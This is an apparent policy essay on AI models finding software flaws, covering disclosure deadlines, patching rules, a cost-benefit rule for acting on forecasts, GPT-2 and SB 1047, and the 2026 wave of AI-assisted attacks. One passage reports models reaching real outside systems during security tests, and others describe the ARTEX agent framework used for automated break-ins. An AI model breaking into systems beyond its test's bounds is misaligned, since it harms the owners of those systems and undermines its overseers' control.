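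The two-day figure is only an assumption, and other companies are sending reports too. Engineers may also be harder to find than money, because a volunteer project will not let a stranger change its code on the first day. This is a strong reason to start early, since someone who joined a project in 2025 could have been a trusted reviewer by the time the reports arrived.

Disclosure rules are much quicker to change. The usual 90-day wait before publishing a flaw assumes that nobody else is likely to find it in the meantime. In 2017, the think tank RAND estimated that outsiders would rediscover about 5.7 percent of the flaws in one private collection within a year, or about 1.4 percent in 90 days. Rediscovery is probably more common now that many people are using AI models to search the same code. If each flaw had a 1 percent chance of being rediscovered each day, someone else would find 60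 percent of flaws within 90 days, 36 percent within 45 days and 13 percent within 14 days.

The 1 percent figure is illustrative, but such collisions do happen. By September, Garrity had identified 18 flaws listed in Anthropic's records that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that secrecy also protects users less than it did, because AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit.

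Someone who finds a software flaw can immediately shorten the deadline for publishing it, but maintainers may not be able to keep up. If the patch isn't ready by then, publication gives attackers the details earlier and leaves users with no fix to install. The curl project sorts flaws by severity instead. Since October 26, it has taken reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where more people can help fix them, and kept private reporting for serious ones. More than 90 percent of its recent reports were below high severity, so this removes most of the private work. This seems better than one shorter deadline for every flaw.

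### What governments can require, including of themselves

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on companies that sell products with digital parts. From September 11, 2026, a manufacturer must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, send details within 72 hours, and file a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The main duties, which start on December 11, 2027, include designing products securely, shipping them without known exploitable flaws, and providing security updates. Volunteers who write software without selling it are largely exempt.

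The reporting rules should give governments better data on attacks, but they do not cover unexploited flaws, which are the great majority of what AI finds. The design duties could do more, because they shift the cost of poor security from buyers, such as hospitals, to sellers. It is too early for evidence on the effects of either. The Commission proposed the law in September 2022, four years before the first reports were due and more than five years before the main duties were to apply.

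Governments can act faster on their own systems. British officials have found at least 400 flaws by scanning government systems, though such a count is more useful alongside the number of flaws fixed. In the United States, CISA issued a directive on June 10, 2026, that sets federal agencies' patching deadlines by risk. According to Cornelißen, the deadline depends on whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could fully automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. In the worst case, an agency has three days to patch and must also check whether someone has already broken in.

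Governments also keep some flaws secret so that their spies or police can use them. In the United States, a panel from several agencies decides case by case whether to tell the software's maker. It disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, and it reviews the ones it keeps about once a year. If each secret flaw had a 1 percent chance of being rediscovered each day, someone else would find 97 percent of them before the next yearly review. The panel could review them monthly instead. It is used to dozens of cases and cannot debate thousands, so it could also disclose by default any flaw that a widely available model can find.

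Machine-checked proofs can rule out whole classes of flaws. An engineer states a property, for example that a program never writes outside its own memory, and software checks a mathematical proof that this holds for every possible input. The proof guarantees only the stated property, so a program can still have other flaws. Verifying seL4, a small operating system core, had taken about 20 person-years by 2009. AI models can now write many such proofs, so verification takes far less human work, but people still have to choose the right properties. Small components that many programs share, such as code for reading image files, are probably the best place to start.

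### Working to the deadline

AISI's comparisons of matched models put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones. Counted from April 7, 2026, that lag means a model like Mythos Preview should have become free to download between August 7 and November 7.

That estimate turned out about right. In July, the open model Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models at exploiting Chrome flaws. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, roughly matched Mythos Preview's successor. So the ability to build advanced exploits was probably not freely available in August, but something close to it was by the end of November. Cheap models could already find some flaws before April, so the deadline for those flaws had already passed.

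Repairs use up much of the available time. If a patch takes two weeks to write and the median organisation takes 43 days to install it, maintainers needed a report by June 11 for half of organisations to be safe by August 7, or by September 11 for half to be safe by November 7. By Garrity's count in early September, only about a tenth of Anthropic's findings had reached a maintainer, so most were going to miss the September 11 deadline. This does not mean that nine-tenths of the danger remained, because Anthropic was prioritising serious flaws.

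The table compares starting from the Mythos announcement with starting from the British NCSC's warning of May 2025, which came 15 to 18 months before the same deadline. The scanning estimates use the 180 and 270 days that Biden's 2023 order allowed for similar pilot projects.

| Measure | Lead time | If started April 7, 2026 | If started May 7, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access for software makers | Days to 8 weeks | In time | In time, but with weaker models |
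| Sorting disclosure by severity | Days to weeks | In time | In time |
| Faster patching rules for agencies | About 9 weeks to issue | June 2026 | July 2025 |
| Governments scanning their own systems | 6 to 9 months | October 2026 to January 2027 | November 2025 to February 2026 |
| Paying people to check and fix flaws | Several months to a year | Partly in time | In time |
| A law like the Cyber Resilience Act | 4 to 5 years | 2030 or 2031 | 2029 or 2030 |
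| Proofs for large existing programs | Years, though AI is shortening this | Too late | Too late for most |

Under the lead-time rule, a government that waited for Mythos could still use the quick measures but had started too late for some of the work that needs trained people. Starting in May 2025 would have helped most with hiring reviewers, scanning government systems and clearing the vulnerability database's backlog, which was already a year old. It would have made little difference to a new law.

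### Measures worth having even if the forecast failed

Faster patching would have been worth paying for even if AI had stayed bad at finding software flaws through 2027, because attackers got in through such flaws in 31 percent of the breaches in Verizon's study. The vulnerability database needed more staff or better tools long before Mythos, and open-source maintainers were already short of time. A government that scanned its own systems with older tools would still have found flaws to fix. The EU proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022 with ordinary attackers in mind, so its value didn't depend on AI getting better at finding flaws.

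Other measures depend much more on the forecast being right. Early access is of little use if the model finds nothing new, though it is easy to cancel. If rediscovery had stayed at RAND's old rate, cutting the 90-day wait for serious flaws would have been a mistake, because maintainers would have had to rush every patch even though someone else would have found only about one flaw in 70 during the wait. At that rate, reviewing secret flaws every month would also have taken up officials' time for very little benefit. Governments and finders could have prepared both changes in 2025 and waited to make them until duplicate reports became common.

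## The cost of acting on a wrong forecast

Preparing for a capability uses resources even if the capability never arrives, and a bad rule can outlast the forecast that justified it. Officials therefore have to decide how sure they need to be before they act. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science on general-purpose AI, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI sometimes improves suddenly, so policymakers often have to weigh its risks before much evidence exists.

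According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society open to serious harm. After a sudden leap in ability, it might be too late to reduce some harms at all, according to the first edition. Collingridge described a similar problem in 1980, but he expected society to learn gradually what a technology does. Each new generation of AI models makes part of that knowledge out of date.

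Triggers ease the dilemma by delaying a measure until there is evidence for it, but someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

### A simple rule for when to act

Let p be the probability that the feared capability arrives within the planning period, B the harm a measure would prevent if it does, and C the cost of the measure. The simplest rule is to act when

p × B > C

which is the same as acting when p is above C/B. B covers only the harm that the measure prevents. If a law would stop a tenth of a $10 billion loss, B is $1 billion.

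This version assumes that a measure costs the same whether the forecast is right or wrong. But a government can cancel some measures once a forecast fails, which makes the mistake cheaper. Let R be the cost if the forecast is right and W the cost if it is wrong. Acting then gains B − R with probability p and loses W with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile when p is above

W / (W + B − R)

Suppose a government is considering three measures (the numbers are invented). The first is to hire engineers to check and fix software flaws for $10 million a year, keeping them for five years if AI proves good at finding flaws, as forecast, and letting them go after one year if it doesn't. The second is a permanent licensing system for AI models, which would cost developers and their customers $300 million a year for ten years whether or not the forecast is right. The third is the same licensing law,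 but expiring after two years unless legislators renew it.

| Measure | Cost if wrong | Cost if right | Harm prevented if right | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | $10 million | $50 million | $250 million | 5% |
| Permanent licensing | $3 billion | $3 billion | $5 billion | 60% |
| Licensing that can expire | $0.6 billion | $3 billion | $5 billion | 23% |

The British NCSC's May 2025 forecast in effect put the chance of fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 at roughly 25 to 35 percent. At 30 percent, the engineers are easily worth hiring and the expiring law is barely worth passing, but the permanent law has an expected loss of $1.5 billion. The expiry clause alone lowers the probability needed to justify the law from 60 percent to 23 percent.

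### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares acting now with never acting, but a government can also wait. Suppose the forecast has a 90 percent chance of being right, and one more year would settle the question. Passing the permanent licensing law now is worth 0.9 × $2 billion − 0.1 × $3 billion, or $1.5 billion. If the harm is spread evenly over ten years, waiting a year means failing to prevent $0.5 billion of harm, but it saves $0.3 billion in costs if the forecast is right and the whole $3 billion if it is wrong. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × $1.8 billion, or $1.62 billion, so it is slightly better than acting now even at 90 percent.

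The answer reverses if half the harm comes in the first year. After a year's wait, the law would cost $2.7 billion and could prevent at most $2.5 billion of harm, so it would no longer be worth passing. AI that finds software flaws may well be closer to this second case, because attackers have the most to gain while decades of old flaws remain unpatched.

B, the harm that licensing would prevent, is also a guess, and often a worse one than p. If licensing prevented $20 billion of harm, the cut-off for the permanent law would be 15 percent. If it prevented $2 billion, the law would never be worth its cost. Since AI forecasts have missed in both directions, a cut-off of 23 percent is much too precise to use, but the gap between 5 and 60 percent is large enough to be useful even if the estimates are far off.

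The rule also adds up costs and benefits regardless of who bears or receives them. Developers would pay for licensing, while the benefits would go to hospitals and their patients, among others. The rule treats a 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion. Anyone who would pay extra to avoid a ruinous or irreversible loss should use a lower cut-off.

An expiry clause may also be weaker in practice than on paper. If the capability has not arrived after two years, supporters of the law can argue that it is only delayed, and they may be right. Licensed companies may also want to keep a system that makes it harder for new companies to compete with them.

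A measure that works can remove the evidence that it was needed, because an averted danger may look the same as a false alarm.

### GPT-2 and the charge of false alarm

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. It withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others online. It published a version less than a tenth of the size, then released larger ones in stages. OpenAI released the full model on November 5, almost nine months after the announcement, and said it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

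Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity and complained that academic researchers could not check its claims. In August, despite the restriction, two young researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model, which they had built from OpenAI's description.

OpenAI presented the delay as an experiment in how to release models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the work OpenAI and its partners did in that time, which included studying how convincing people found the text and building a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the full model's output.

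The lack of misuse before November could mean the delay worked or the model was not very dangerous. But no large wave of misuse became public after the full release either, which suggests fears about this model were mostly wrong.

OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 was not necessarily a bad decision. OpenAI could end the delay at any time, and the direct harm was a few months of lost research, so even a fairly small chance of serious misuse could have justified it. The damage to credibility may have been greater, because sceptics could point to GPT-2 the next time a developer called a model too dangerous to release. The simple rule does not account for that damage.

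### The veto of SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have been a much more permanent measure. Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost. He feared that it would give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also thought it would impose strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model, and he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI.

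Many open-source developers feared the bill would make them responsible for what strangers did with modified copies of their models. Supporters, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, considered its duties modest. Large developers had already promised governments they would test their models for severe risks, and the bill would have made such promises binding.

The two sides disagreed less about the probability of a catastrophe than about the bill's benefits and costs. Newsom accepted that a catastrophe was possible but doubted that the bill would prevent one at a reasonable cost.

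Later evidence partly supports him about small models, since cheap ones could find some of the flaws that Mythos Preview became famous for discovering. But Mythos Preview, which built exploits far more reliably than earlier models, came from one of the large developers that the bill targeted. A law that doesn't cover small models can still be useful for large ones, unless it makes people less careful.

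Newsom asked a group of academics to study the question, and their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) came out the following June. It treats the evidence dilemma as a central problem and builds directly on the international report. SB 53, a milder law, took effect in January 2026, so California waited about a year longer and got weaker duties. The delay seems to have done fairly little harm, because nobody has publicly linked a frontier model to a loss in 2025 on the scale that SB 1047 covered. The weaker duties could do more, since they are still in force.

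### How much proof to ask for

Newsom's demand for empirical analysis is part of a wider call for evidence-based AI policy. Supporters of this approach want regulators to meet a high standard of proof, so that rules address real harms and do not lock in a mistaken guess.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) agrees that policymakers need evidence but argues that too high a standard of evidence makes them systematically neglect some risks. It points out that opponents of regulation made similar appeals to evidence in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, to play down the urgency, delay rules and protect industry.

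These precedents are a good reason to look at who is asking for more proof, but they are weaker evidence about any particular AI risk. Smoking was already killing people in 1965, whereas a 2023 forecast of AI hacking was about something that had barely begun.

Casper and colleagues conclude that regulation should first help people find, study and debate AI's risks. They list 15 goals of this kind and find that seven governments, including the US, Britain, China and the EU, could do much more. The decision rule favours this approach. A duty to report test results is cheap and easy to repeal, so even a low probability of harm justifies it, and the results improve the next estimate of p. On this basis, even an official who doubted that AI would ever find a serious software flaw would have had reason to keep the US reporting duty of 2023.

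Someone who sincerely wants evidence before acting should therefore support paying to collect it. Opposing both the rule and the reporting duty is much harder to defend than opposing the rule alone.

### Did attacks follow the capability?

A forecast can correctly predict a capability but misjudge the harm it will cause. After the Mythos announcement, the security researcher Joshua Saxe, in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, criticised the assumption that if AI's ability to find flaws grows exponentially, attacks will too. He argued that, by that logic, cheap chatbots should already have caused a flood of scams, and deepfake tools a flood of misinformation. Both harms had appeared, but on a much smaller scale than the loudest warnings implied.

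Saxe's explanation is that attackers choose the easiest way to get what they want. Most can already get it with simple phishing, stolen passwords or well-known flaws, so a shortage of new flaws does not hold them back. Saxe still expected attackers to adopt AI gradually, and wanted analysts to ask which groups a better model would help and what those groups would do with it.

A reader replied that the predicted surge in AI-enabled internet crime had happened. Losses to internet crime reported to the FBI rose about fivefold, from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025. But much of that growth came before AI voice and chat tools were widespread, and the totals do not show how much AI contributed.

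Until early autumn 2026, the evidence seemed to support Saxe. As of September 22, more than five months after the Mythos announcement, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On November 3, the head of the NCSC warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. Even then, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months*).

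Three weeks later, NCSC officials reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements can be true, because AI-assisted attacks could rise sharply while exploitation overall lagged behind the surge in patches. But an official who had waited for the NCSC to confirm a rise would have started acting more than two months after the rise began.

Figures from Japan suggest the change was sharp. Businesses there reported 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal data between October 1 and 16, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). They had reported 303 in all of September and 1,256 in the previous fiscal year. The daily rate in the first 16 days of October was about five times September's.

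*Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the Japanese site Nippon.com, attributes many of these attacks to AI tools. The count alone cannot show that AI tools were responsible, because it measures reports, and one breach at a shared supplier can produce dozens. The increase also started earlier, with businesses reporting about 190 cases a month from April to August, nearly twice the previous year's average.

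Reuters reporter Raphael Satter surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms in several countries for *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Most reported large increases in breaches in October, and many put the rise at 30 to 100 percent. On October 29, the Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. Some of these firms profit from alarm, but firms turning customers away have less reason to exaggerate.

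On December 5, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of campaigns that had targeted critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement around the world since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) The FBI named no victims and gave no count. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), CISA said that week that it had responded to "numerous" incidents, but did not separate attempts from successful break-ins.

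Much of the FBI's warning is about ARTEX, a free program that lets an AI model plan and carry out a break-in step by step. Its makers released it in July for people to test their own defences, and attackers adopted it within weeks. People still chose the targets and supervised the attacks. Microsoft reported that one group linked to China used ARTEX to try to sign in to cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organisations, and sometimes gained privileged access in under three hours. In another campaign, Chinese hackers targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine.

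The agencies agree that the methods were old:

| Source | What was new | What was not |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC, November 24 | Speed, persistence and low cost | The weaknesses that attackers exploited |
| CISA, early December | Tempo and the number of targets at once | Tactics and vulnerabilities |
| FBI, December 5 | Fast chaining of small errors | The errors, such as badly configured systems and exposed passwords |

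Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC said basic good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The automated tools are also noisy, so defenders can spot them fairly easily, though later versions may be quieter.

Saxe was therefore largely right about how attackers would use AI, but seems to have underestimated how soon it would matter. A shortage of labour, rather than of new exploits, was holding most attackers back, and AI agents relieved it. Brundage and colleagues had predicted this in 2018. Finding flaws also mattered, but in a more ordinary form than the Mythos announcement suggested. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an AI agent, with almost no instructions, took 90 minutes to find and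 exploit a very common type of flaw.

None of this proves how many attacks AI caused. No agency has published a count of attacks with and without AI, and publicity may have led more victims to look for breaches and report them. Officials also attributed most of November's big technology outages in the US to technical problems rather than attackers, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). Still, agencies in two countries and most of the firms in Satter's survey described a rise in attacks over the same few weeks, soon after ARTEX spread, and AI is the most likely explanation for a good part of it.

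A government that had prepared only for unknown flaws in major software would have prepared for the wrong attack, because patching Firefox does nothing about an exposed password. Spending the same money on basic security would have protected it much better, even if its forecast of how the attackers would get in had been wrong.

### Resilience and controls on models

Some scholars want policy to depend less on forecasts. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this will lead to superintelligence. They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience,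 a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected defence.

This approach suits uncertain forecasts because good backups and faster patching are useful whenever a capability arrives. The autumn attacks also support it, because governments cannot recall the models that many attackers reportedly used. According to an analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike whom Johnson quotes, these attackers got by with older open models, whose safeguards are easy to defeat.

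Removing the attack software did not work either. GitHub took ARTEX down on October 8. A later count found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, and 7,596 of them first appeared after the removal, though some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers.

But resilience needs early decisions too. On November 3, Britain announced £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses across the economy, and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. The NCSC had warned eighteen months earlier that AI would transform the search for flaws. Organisations have known for decades that they should install patches and retire old systems, but many have not, because delay saves money. The government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches that insecure products cause, which could change that incentive but would take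 years.

People who want controls on the models themselves think resilience is not enough. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by the blogger oliviahelens, answers Narayanan and Kapoor's essay calling AI a "normal technology". It attributes the popularity of their essay mainly to wishful thinking, and calls for urgent work on governance and on aligning AI with human aims. Readers' motives don't affect whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right, but there are better arguments for controls.

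One objection to relying on resilience is that it is too slow or too weak against some harms, such as the biological weapons that worry Leicht and Phillips-Robins. Controls may also be a more direct response when the developer's own model causes the harm. In the summer of 2026, models from four large developers reached real outside systems during security tests. Stricter testing rules could have prevented that. In many cases, so could better security at the targets, because most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

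The best argument for controls is that a developer can end a delay at any time, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but cannot take back a model that anyone has been free to download. For an open-weight model with a plausible dangerous ability, a few months of testing before release is therefore a small, reversible step. Waiting helps less if a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A delay by one country's developers may then give defenders only a few extra weeks, which justifies the delay only if they are ready to use the time.
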